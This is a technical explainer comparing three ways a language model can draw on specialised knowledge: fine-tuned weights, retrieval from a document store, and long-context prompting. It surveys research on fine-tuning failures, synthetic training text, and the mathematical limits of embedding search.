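# Weights, Retrieval or Context Window: Where a Language Model's Knowledge Is Kept

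## The three places a language model can draw knowledge from

A language model is a computer program that continues text. When it answers a question, its facts can come from three places: the numbers inside the model, which training has set; a collection of documents that software searches when the question arrives; or documents that someone supplies with the question. An organisation that wants a model to use specialised knowledge, such as case files, drug data or its own accounts, has to choose one of these places or combine them. The choice affects accuracy, cost, and how easily the organisation can later trace an answer to its source, remove a fact, or keep it from some readers.

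### Basic vocabulary

The small pieces are tokens: whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a help page from the company behind ChatGPT, puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. In symbols, the model gives a text of N tokens the probability

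p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

which is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. Nothing in this formula concerns facts as such. Still, a model cannot reliably predict the word that follows "the capital of France is" unless it has the fact in some usable form, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from the developer of the Claude models, accordingly treats factual recall as a side effect of learning to predict text.

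The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the units it feeds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), when the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts these weights to improve its performance. The long first round of training, called pretraining, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. After training, the weights stay fixed while the model answers. Weights are also called parameters, so what a model can state from its weights alone, without consulting a document, is called parametric knowledge.

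Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller, chosen body of text. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each specialised version takes up as much storage as the original. An adapter takes up less because it is a small set of extra weights, trained while the original weights stay frozen. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the kind now in common use, which replaces a frozen table of weights W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W₀. If W₀ has 12,288 rows and columns, it holds about 151 million numbers. With B four columns wide and A four rows high, the adapter for that table holds fewer than 100,000. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each specialised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, though running it still requires the original model. The operator can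 attach the adapter, subtract it or swap in a different one.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, computed so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Search software that compares embeddings can match a question about a "budget" to a passage about a "spending ceiling". OpenAI says its search service finds related passages even when they share few or no keywords with the query.

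Finally, the context window is the text a model can read at once when producing an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the data used in training. The company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have windows of a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

### One memo in three places

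Suppose the only record of a company's €4.2 million budget for a project called Heron is an internal memo from its finance office, and an employee asks a language model for the figure. The model's training data did not include the memo, so the model may reply that it lacks the information or produce a plausible figure. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) reports that a model with no documents to consult invented realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

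The company has three ways to supply the missing fact.

| | Weights | Retrieval | Long-context prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company stores | Altered weights, or an adapter | The memo's text, with an embedding for search | The memo as an ordinary file |
| Where the durable copy sits | Inside the model's own files | In the document store | In the company's folders |
| What the model reads when asked | The question | The question and a few passages | The question and the whole folder |

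To put the figure in the weights, the company fine-tunes the model on the memo. The training algorithm works through the text token by token and adjusts the weights so that "€4.2 million" becomes a more likely continuation of "Heron's budget is". This produces many small numerical changes, none of which can be read as a statement about Heron, though using an adapter at least keeps them in a separate file. If the training works, the model can give the figure without the memo. But it may not work, since, as Roberts and colleagues point out, the usual training objective doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

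With retrieval (often called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), the company leaves the model unchanged and adds the memo to a document store, a collection of texts with a search index. When the employee asks a question, software searches for the stored passages that best match it and copies them into the context window. The model reads the sentence about Heron there and repeats the figure. It retains nothing after answering, so if the company removes the memo from the store and the employee asks again in a fresh conversation, the model no longer has the figure.

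Long-context prompting skips the search. The employee, or an application acting for the employee, puts the entire finance folder in the window before the question. A chat application sends the whole window to the model again at every turn, as Anthropic explains. The copy in the window is temporary, because when the conversation approaches the size limit, the application may replace earlier text with a summary, which can drop details such as a budget figure. Some assistants also keep notes between conversations. The durable copy of these notes is a saved file, which software inserts into the window when the next conversation begins, so they are not a fourth place.

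Retrieval and long-context prompting share their last step, in which the model receives the added text as tokens in its context window. A model with weights θ that answers a question x from its weights alone computes p_θ(y | x), where y is the answer. Fine-tuning changes the answer by changing θ. With documents in the window, the model computes p_θ(y | x, z), where z is the added text and θ is unchanged. This holds whether z came from a search index or a user pasted it in.

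The two methods differ in who selects z and how much of it the model has to read. In retrieval, search software selects a short z for each question, so the system can fail before the model reads anything, by fetching the wrong memo. In long-context prompting, a person or an application chooses a whole collection in advance, and the model must find the relevant line itself. That takes more processing, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows. The boundary is not always sharp, because many current systems let the model decide whether to search, read the results and search again, and a search may return a whole file. Bansal and Agarwal's (2026) survey of the field, *Beyond the Parameters*, nevertheless draws the same three-way division between what the weights hold, what the prompt provides, and what a system fetches from outside when the question comes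 in.

### Early history

Work on language models as stores of knowledge goes back to 2019, when Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave pretrained models sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". Their best model, BERT-large, ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on about 34,000 facts covering 41 kinds of relation. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected BART, a model with 400 million weights, to an index of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words, and joined the retrieved passages to the question before BART wrote its answer. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people had typed into a search engine, this system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for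 a model with 11 billion weights and no documents. Others had already paired a language model with a search index. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) lists REALM, also from 2020, among the first systems to build retrieval into pretraining.

### Why the choice is never exclusive

A model connected to a document store can still draw on knowledge in its weights. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, while a system that could only copy phrases from the passages would have scored zero. They also traced their system word by word as it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. One retrieved document strongly influenced the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but its influence faded after the first word, and the weights supplied the rest. BART on its own completed the title correctly when given only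 "The Sun".

In another test, Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held each of 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, using a Wikipedia index from one date or the other. When the index matched the year in question, the system was right about 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. It named only 12% of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index, and only 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. Replacing the documents was enough to change most of the answers without further training, so in this test the system relied much more on its document store than on its weights. It is less certain how far this applies to current models, because BART was small and larger models hold more in their weights.

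*NanoKnow* (2026) compares closed-book answering, in which the model is given only the question, with open-book answering, in which it is also given a relevant passage, across several sizes of a model called nanochat. Larger versions answered more questions closed-book. Every version improved a good deal with a passage, though on average the relative gain shrank as the models grew. The passages came from nanochat's own pretraining data, so even text the models had already trained on helped them when it was in the context window.

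The two sources can also disagree. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that language models often ignore the text they receive, since it can conflict with what they learned in pretraining. If the company had fine-tuned its model last year on an older memo that gave Heron €3.8 million, and this year put the new memo in a document store, the window would contain one figure while the weights favoured another, and the employee might get either. Deleting the new memo would not remove the old figure from the weights. One response is to keep such facts out of the weights, as in the "limited memory" models that *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) describes, whose training leaves out factual values that the model can look up in a database.

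Most deployed systems mix the methods. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers often keep large models up to date by continually fine-tuning them and giving them access to external databases of recent facts. OpenAI's documentation for its *File search* tool, which searches uploaded files, describes those files as an addition to the model's "inherent knowledge". In practice, an organisation is deciding where to put knowledge that supplements what the model learned in pretraining, which the organisation usually did not choose and cannot list.

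### Four questions about control

Besides accuracy and price, an organisation deciding where to keep knowledge can consider whether each place lets readers trace an answer to its source and lets the organisation delete the knowledge later, limit it to certain users, and keep hazardous material from people who might misuse it.

If someone doubts the €4.2 million figure, a retrieval system can help them trace it by showing the passages it placed in the context window. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged this advantage in 2020 and contrasted it with their own model, which spread its knowledge across the weights "in an inexplicable way". However, a displayed passage doesn't prove that the answer came from it. If the weights also contain the figure, the model might have given the same answer without reading the memo.

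The company may want to delete the figure because it was wrong, or because the memo names a person who has asked for removal. Deleting a file from a document store is routine, at least if nobody has made other copies, but knowledge in weights isn't stored in a separate file that can be deleted. Roberts and colleagues listed the inability to update or remove specific knowledge as a drawback of their approach, and the problem has persisted. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) makes a similar point about newer designs that compress a body of text into an add-on module, which the developer has to retrain or rebuild to add or revise a fact.

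Offices often need to limit access by user, for example by allowing only the finance team, and not the sales team, to see Heron's budget. Software can check a person's permissions before it copies a document into the context window, whereas a model with a single set of fine-tuned weights uses those weights to answer every user. Training a separate adapter for each team is a possible compromise.

Containment is easier to illustrate if the memo holds a laboratory protocol for producing a lethal pathogen instead of a project budget. The company would then have to consider people who actively want the contents, including people who might get hold of the model itself. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The difficulty is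 greatest with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Everyone who downloads such a model gets any hazardous knowledge in its weights. Its developers cannot recall it after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

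## Training new facts into the weights

An organisation can train its documents into a model by continued pretraining on the unaltered documents or by supervised fine-tuning on questions paired with answers. Either method can update all the weights or only an adapter. Running the training is routine, but a model trained on a document often cannot answer questions about it, and the most effective remedies need hundreds or thousands of times as much text as the document contains.

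### What each kind of training changes

Continued pretraining applies the objective from pretraining to new text. For a document with tokens s₁, …, s_T, the training algorithm tries to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −∑ₜ log p_θ(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁),

which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of text, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces it:

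θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Here ∇L is the list of calculated effects, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the shift. One pass through the whole text is an epoch, and training usually takes several. Training on the Heron memo raises the figure's probability after the memo's wording, but the loss doesn't include the figure's probability after "How much can the Heron team spend?", so that probability may not rise.

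Supervised fine-tuning starts from the question. Its usual loss has the same form but counts only the tokens of the answer y, given the question x:

L(θ) = −∑ₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) points out that each training example teaches the model how to answer, including how much detail to give and how confident to sound, and also requires it to state particular facts.

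With an adapter, the training algorithm calculates the same loss on the same text but changes only the adapter's weights. Training only those weights does not make a fact easier to learn.

### Why one reading is rarely enough

A specialised document may state a fact only once, but a model has to train on hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, according to Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. They tested this on 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. Before continued pretraining, Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, correctly answered 39.5% of 4,609 four-option questions about these texts without access to the texts. After continued pretraining on the raw texts, it scored lower. They suggest that heavy training on such a narrow body of text may have damaged the model's general command of English, and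 that the texts expressed each piece of knowledge in too few ways.

Other experiments with raw text found small gains. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, trained a similar model repeatedly on the Wikipedia articles behind a set of obscure questions, and its accuracy rose from 7.4% to 15.9%. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, used two technical manuals, a set of little-known Wikipedia facts and descriptions of 24 fictitious companies, and average accuracy rose from 13.8% to 17.6%. More repetition would not have helped much. On the company texts, the model's loss on held-out questions was lowest within seven epochs and then climbed sharply, which suggests that the model was fitting the wording rather than the content. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, had earlier concluded that models struggle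 to learn new facts from raw text and that many variations of each fact might help.

#### Facts that work in one direction

Even when training varies the wording of a fact, a model can fail to recall it in the reverse order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each set contained 30 facts with 30 paraphrases apiece, and every paraphrase kept the original order of name and description. For facts trained with the description first, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked with the name. For facts trained with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. Given the description of one of these name-first facts, the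 model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Adding facts about other celebrities in both orders made no difference. The same kind of model handles the reversal easily when the statement is in its context window.

The loss function explains much of why a model can learn a fact in one direction but not the other. Training on "A is B" strengthens the prediction of B from A but doesn't reward predicting A from B. A model fine-tuned on "Heron's budget is €4.2 million" could therefore give Heron's budget but fail to say which project has a budget of €4.2 million.

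An early remedy, proposed in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), was to train on each text a second time with the word order reversed and the names left intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, still scored near zero on reversed questions after ordinary training. They then put a copy of each passage, with some words blanked out, before the full passage, so that the model sometimes had to predict the name that came first from the rest. Accuracy rose to 45.0% on the fictitious celebrities and 16.7% on statements about nonsense words, but fell back to zero when they never blanked out that name. Inside the model, the representation of the reversed fact was far from that of the original, so the training had apparently stored two separate entries rather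 than one fact usable in both directions.

#### Facts that do not combine

Many useful questions require combining two facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, each with about seven billion weights, on such questions. The researchers generated more than 10,000 four-option questions about events in 2024 that were not covered in the models' pretraining. Continued pretraining on the source articles raised accuracy from 28–33% to 32–39%, compared with 25% for guessing. Supervised fine-tuning reached 81–88%. However, one language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions from the same short chunks of text, so the fine-tuned models may have been trained on many of the connections they were tested on. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that they could combine facts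 learned separately.

The difficulty seems to come more from storing facts in weights than from reasoning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, gave models the same invented information either by fine-tuning or in the context window. One dataset tested reversals of comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and another tested deductions from a hierarchy of 110 made-up categories. The models generally drew these inferences more flexibly from context. A model can relate any part of the text in its context to the question, but after fine-tuning it has only the predictions that training strengthened. Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having the model draw inferences from the facts in context and adding those inferences to the training data.

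### Hallucination after training on new facts

Learning new facts can also make a model less accurate about what it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learned unfamiliar facts slowly during supervised fine-tuning and, as they learned them, made more errors on questions within their existing knowledge.

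Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in a follow-up study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They sorted simple Wikipedia questions by whether a model always or never answered them correctly before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts of each sort and held back other known facts as a test. Accuracy on the held-back facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the question-and-answer format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. In a second run without new facts, accuracy stayed at around 96%, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning alone.

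The researchers also varied the names in the new facts. Teaching the model that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the city-like names with random identifiers, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This suggests that the errors came from interference between facts with similar internal representations, rather than from a lack of room in the model. A company teaching a model about products or clients with ordinary-sounding names would face a higher risk of such errors.

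One remedy keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first trained on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy, and then trained on everything with the loss

L = L_task + λ L_distill,

where L_task is the ordinary loss, L_distill measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's, and λ sets the balance. The drop on old facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new ones. Adapters of various sizes offered no comparable protection. These were small models answering short questions, though the pattern held on the two larger ones in the study, with seven and eight billion weights.

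Models also make errors because they have learned to answer even when they lack the knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that a fine-tuned model facing an unfamiliar question imitates the responses it practised on unfamiliar training examples. Becker and colleagues tried removing the unfamiliar material. They split each training answer into single claims, questioned the base model about each one, and rewrote the answer without the claims it could not recall consistently. This makes a model more cautious but teaches it no new facts. In biographies of 500 people, the share of claims supported by evidence rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the model refused 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell by about half.

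### Rewriting the documents before training

When a model fails to learn facts from the documents it is trained on, the leading remedy is to have a language model write many new texts about each document and train on those. This method is called synthetic continued pretraining and can take several forms.

Yang, Band and colleagues built a version named EntiGraph. A language model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, and then writes a separate text about how each chosen pair or trio relates. If one paragraph links A to B and another links B to C, some of these texts will spell out the link between A and C, which the original never stated. In their simplified mathematical account, accuracy after t synthetic texts is roughly

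p + C(1 − ∑ₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ).

A share p of all possible links appears directly in the source, and C reflects the share that a reader could deduce from it. Pairs of type k make up a fraction μ(k), and each new text has a chance aₖ of covering one of them. Gains are quick at first, while new texts are still covering easy pairs, and then slow down. Rewriting the documents can't add links that they don't imply. The formula closely matched measured accuracy up to 455 million synthetic tokens, where the model scored 56.2%.

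In Active Reading, a method from Lin and colleagues, the model proposes ways of studying each document, such as a timeline, an analogy or a quiz, and then carries them out. With about four billion words of training text for each method, paraphrases brought accuracy on the obscure Wikipedia questions to 25.7%, synthetic questions and answers to 47.9%, and Active Reading to 66.3%. The untrained model scored 65.9% with the right articles in its context window. On questions about company accounts, many of which need calculation or reasoning, the trained model scored only about 27%, compared with 44% for the untrained model with the documents in its context window.

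Writing effective training texts may not require elaborate methods. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used seven fixed instructions, such as explaining the text as a teacher would, writing a case study and drawing out implications, to generate up to 3,200 new texts from each of 200 short Wikipedia passages. Training on these texts raised the closed-book accuracy of Qwen 2.5 with seven billion weights from 31.3% to 91.3%, about the same as the 91.4% it scored when it could read the passages. Accuracy depended heavily on the number of texts. In the same setting, five synthetic texts per passage, the number used by an earlier method called SEAL, gave 58.2%, and 27 gave 70.7%. SEAL trains its text generator by reinforcement learning, and it levelled off at 74.2% because its outputs became repetitive.

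These results partly conflict on plain paraphrasing, which scaled poorly for Yang, Band and Lin but reached 86.9% on the 200 passages. The difference probably lies in the questions. The answers to the passage questions are phrases from the text, whereas the questions on the 265 articles and books test understanding of a long document. Even the method of Tang, Wang and colleagues reached only 57.0% on those.

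When Lin and colleagues trained a model on 4 and then 16 times as many articles, its recall of the original ones fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in a large amount of ordinary pretraining text. With the same method, they trained an eight-billion-weight model on all of Wikipedia. It scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, up from 7.3% and ahead of a model with 405 billion weights. The training used eight trillion tokens, half of them ordinary text.

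Pulivarthi and colleagues tested a method that takes less computation because it skips the rewriting. In every epoch, they replaced a random selection of the input tokens but left the tokens to be predicted unchanged, so the model never saw the same input twice. Average accuracy reached 27.7%, so most answers were still wrong. On the company texts, a variant of the method performed as well as training on ten times as much paraphrased text, with about 15% of the computation. Combining the method with paraphrases worked better than either alone.

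### Imitating a model that can read the document

Context distillation uses the model's own open-book answers as its lesson. Two copies of the model receive a question x, but only one, frozen, also has the document z in its context window. Training adjusts the other copy to reduce

L(θ) = E_x [ KL( p_θ₀(· | x, z) ‖ p_θ(· | x) ) ],

where θ₀ are the original weights, E_x is an average over questions, and KL measures the gap between the two copies' probabilities for the next token. The student receives a full set of probabilities at every position, which is more information than a single correct token. This is a different use of a frozen copy from the one in Kaplan and colleagues, where the copy has not read the new document and serves to protect old knowledge. The price is a supply of synthetic questions for each document, plus the computation for the frozen copy to read the document while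 answering them.

Cartridges, a method from 2025, applies this objective to a compact block of numbers rather than to the model's weights. The block takes the place of the processed document in the model's memory, so the operator can load one block per collection. Cartridges belongs to a family of methods in which a small trained component attached to a frozen model stands in for text. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) call this family context parameterization in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

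### One adapter per document

Document-specific adapters belong to the same family. In the version that Tang, Ni and colleagues tested, the model writes one rewording of a passage and three question-answer pairs about it, and a very small adapter trains on these for one epoch. When a question arrives, software finds the relevant passages and adds their adapters together:

Δθ = Δθ₁ + Δθ₂ + … + Δθₖ.

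The model then answers with weights θ + Δθ and no passage in its window. The test used 600 questions about 300 news articles from 2025, too recent to be in the models' training data, and supplied the correct passages' adapters directly. With the adapters alone, the three models scored between 9% and 20%, compared with 7–16% unaided and 64–70% with the passages in the prompt. Using the adapters and the text together gave 70–77%, so the adapters held some useful information even though they lost most of the detail.

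Training thousands of adapters takes a lot of computation, so some researchers have built a second network that reads a document and immediately outputs an adapter for it. In the same test, models with these generated adapters did no better than the unaided model. Adapters for unrelated passages were almost identical, which suggests that the second network had learned a general adjustment for answering questions and little about any particular passage.

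The weak scores may be due more to the training text than to the adapter format, since each passage received only a handful of synthetic texts. The amount of synthetic text varies greatly across these experiments.

| Study | Source material | Training text per source document | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Band and colleagues | 265 articles and books | About 1.7 million tokens | 39.5% → 56.2% |
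| Tang, Wang and colleagues | 200 short passages | About 600,000 tokens | 31.3% → 91.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | 6 million Wikipedia articles | About 170,000 tokens | 7.3% → 23.5% |
| Pulivarthi and colleagues | Four small collections | The original text, altered afresh each epoch | 13.8% → 27.7% |
| Tang, Ni and colleagues | 807 news passages | One rewording and three question-answer pairs | 15.8% → 20.3% (largest model) |

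The rows use different questions and models, so the accuracies are not a ranking.

### What fine-tuning does reliably

Fine-tuning is much better at changing how a model responds than at teaching it new facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that their model learned the answer format within two epochs, before it had learned many of the new facts. A judging model preferred 38.8% of its responses before it was trained on 15,000 general instructions, and 50.5% afterwards. This is probably because format and style are repeated more often than individual facts. Every example shows the format, and a house style or technical vocabulary recurs throughout a company's documents, but a given budget figure may appear in a single sentence.

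Task skill can improve in the same way, though less consistently. Tang, Ni and colleagues trained one general adapter on 400 question-answering examples. With the adapter, a small model's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 28.3% to 47.3% when the right passages were in its context. A larger model, which was already better at the task, got slightly worse.

Training can even teach a model a task while teaching it almost none of the new facts in the examples. A language model's layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of the factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention weights, the model answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly but learned just 1% of the new facts. Its accuracy on knowledge held back from training stayed at 93%.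 A company could use this kind of training to teach a model the layout of its budget reports, then supply the figures when someone asks for them.

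## Supplying documents through retrieval or a long prompt

A retrieval system can lose a fact at any of several steps before the model reads anything. A long prompt avoids those steps, but it takes up a lot of memory, and the model uses its contents less reliably as the prompt gets longer.

### The retrieval pipeline

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, or chunks. Splitting can separate a fact from the words that identify it. If the Heron memo names the project in its first paragraph and gives the budget in its fourth, the passage with the budget may read only "The board approved €4.2 million for the year". A search for Heron's budget could return the first paragraph and miss the fourth. Bansal and Agarwal list this fragmentation and weakness on questions about a whole collection among the main limits of basic retrieval.

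An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of typically about 1,000 numbers and rarely more than 4,096. The list is the same length however long the passage is, so some detail is lost. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes this step as an information bottleneck, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that widely available embedding models have blind spots for particular people, places and things.

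When a question arrives, software converts it into a list q of the same length and scores each passage x by the dot product:

s(q, x) = q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + q_d x_d.

Most systems scale every list to length one, so the score depends only on direction. With two numbers per list, a question at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against a passage at (1, 0). The software returns the k passages with the highest scores. In a large index, it usually checks only the most promising candidates, so it can miss the closest passage. A high score shows only that two texts are similar, so last year's memo on Heron's budget would probably score about as high as this year's. The number of such false matches grows with the index.

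Many systems add a keyword search to catch exact terms. The standard method, BM25, ranks passages by how often the question's words occur in them and gives rare words more weight. It easily finds an invoice number but can miss a passage about a "spending ceiling" when the question says "budget". A hybrid system merges the two rankings, for example by giving each passage the score

∑ᵢ 1 / (c + rankᵢ),

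where rankᵢ is its place in ranking i and c is a constant. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, point out that this method, reciprocal rank fusion, works without putting the two sets of scores on a common scale.

A reranker then examines the top candidates more closely. An embedding model processes the question and the passage separately, whereas a reranker processes them together and can relate the words in one to those in the other. This takes too much computation to do for a whole collection, so the reranker works only on the passages the first search found and cannot recover any it missed.

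Finally, software copies the top few passages into the prompt. Even when a passage arrives intact, its formatting can keep the model from using it. In *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave small models a list of paired identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. Replacing the hyphens in the identifiers with ampersands reduced the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat from 81.0% to 10.2%. That model dates from 2023, and current models are unlikely to show such a large drop, but the result is a reason to test the format as well as the search.

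### What a fixed-size embedding cannot return

Some failures of embedding search have a mathematical cause. For any fixed number of dimensions, a large enough collection contains sets of documents that no query can retrieve together.

Suppose a company has four project memos, for Heron, Ibis, Kite and Lark, and each pair of projects shares a different supplier. That gives six questions of the form "Which projects use this supplier?", each with two correct memos. If each embedding has only two numbers and length one, every memo and every question is a point on a circle. The two highest-scoring memos are the two nearest to the question, and these are always neighbours on the circle. With the memos in the order Heron, Ibis, Kite, Lark, no question can have Heron and Kite, or Ibis and Lark, as its top two. Changing the order only changes which pairs fail. A third number solves the problem, because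 the memos can then sit at the corners of a tetrahedron and a question can point between any two of them.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general limit. They require every correct document to score at least 2γ higher than every incorrect one, so that small errors don't change the result. If a collection has n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there must be a question that returns it, then the number of dimensions d has to satisfy

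C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ,

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof treats the ideal question for each set as a point at distance one from the origin. For any two different sets, each contains a document that the other lacks, and the required gap in scores forces their two questions to lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the questions therefore don't overlap, yet they all fit inside a single ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the volumes gives the formula.

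With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, a million documents need at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. For ten million documents and sets of 1,000, the minimum is 4,257, more dimensions than the largest embeddings in common use have. The true requirements are higher. In the example of the four memos, the formula allows 121 sets in two dimensions, but the geometry allows only four. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to make every pair from 100 documents retrievable, they needed more than 18 dimensions, compared with the formula's minimum of 4.

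#### Whether the limit explains real failures

Weller and colleagues also built a test, LIMIT, from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. Its 1,000 questions take the form "Who likes apples?", and each has two correct descriptions. These all come from a pool of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair. Models with one embedding per document found less than 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100 results. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 65% for a model that keeps a small embedding for each token and nearly 90% for BM25. BM25, which searches by keyword, did well because the questions and descriptions shared exact words. When Weller and colleagues substituted synonyms in a version with only the 46 descriptions, BM25's score fell by more than 89%.

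The theorem probably doesn't explain these low scores. Weller and colleagues could fit the 46 descriptions into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly, while the models that failed had as many as 4,096. Later mathematical work also makes the limit look less severe. Wang, Yin and colleagues report in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that if any gap in scores will do, however small, the necessary number of dimensions depends on k but not on the number of documents. For the largest possible gap, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient. This grows slowly with n, which helps explain why about 1,000 dimensions can serve very large collections when each question has few correct documents.

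Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, looked for the cause in 20 datasets. They kept the document embeddings fixed and calculated an embedding for each question that ranked the correct documents as high as they could. On nearly every dataset, these embeddings found at least 95% of the correct documents, while those that trained models produced for the same questions rarely found more than 50%. After fine-tuning on some of LIMIT's questions, one model answered those perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct descriptions for new questions, although training had covered all 46 descriptions. The main difficulty therefore seems to be turning a question into the right embedding, not a lack of room in the index. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is partly due to how they fine-tuned the models.

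Keeping several embeddings per document can help. In the same experiment, a fine-tuned model that did this found 99.8% of the correct descriptions for new questions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that several embeddings can compactly represent some patterns of relevance for which a single embedding would need exponentially many dimensions. Putting all the documents in the context window also works when there are few of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly with all 1,000 questions and all 46 descriptions in its context window.

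### Searches that the model runs itself

A model that can run commands can search repeatedly instead of relying on a single list of passages. In *Keyword search is all you need* (2026), software first shows the model the metadata of every file in a folder. The model then writes a search command, the software runs it, and the model reads the output, updates its answer and decides whether to search again, up to a set number of rounds. To find Heron's budget, it might search for "Heron", learn that the finance office uses the code "P-17", search for that code, and open the one file that contains both the code and an amount.

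*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that require combining clues from different documents in a collection of about 100,000. With embedding search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of the questions correctly at a total cost of $1,440. With file tools such as grep, which finds lines containing a given word or pattern, it answered 80.0% correctly for $1,016. The system with file tools also ran in different software, Claude Code, so the tools may not account for the whole gain.

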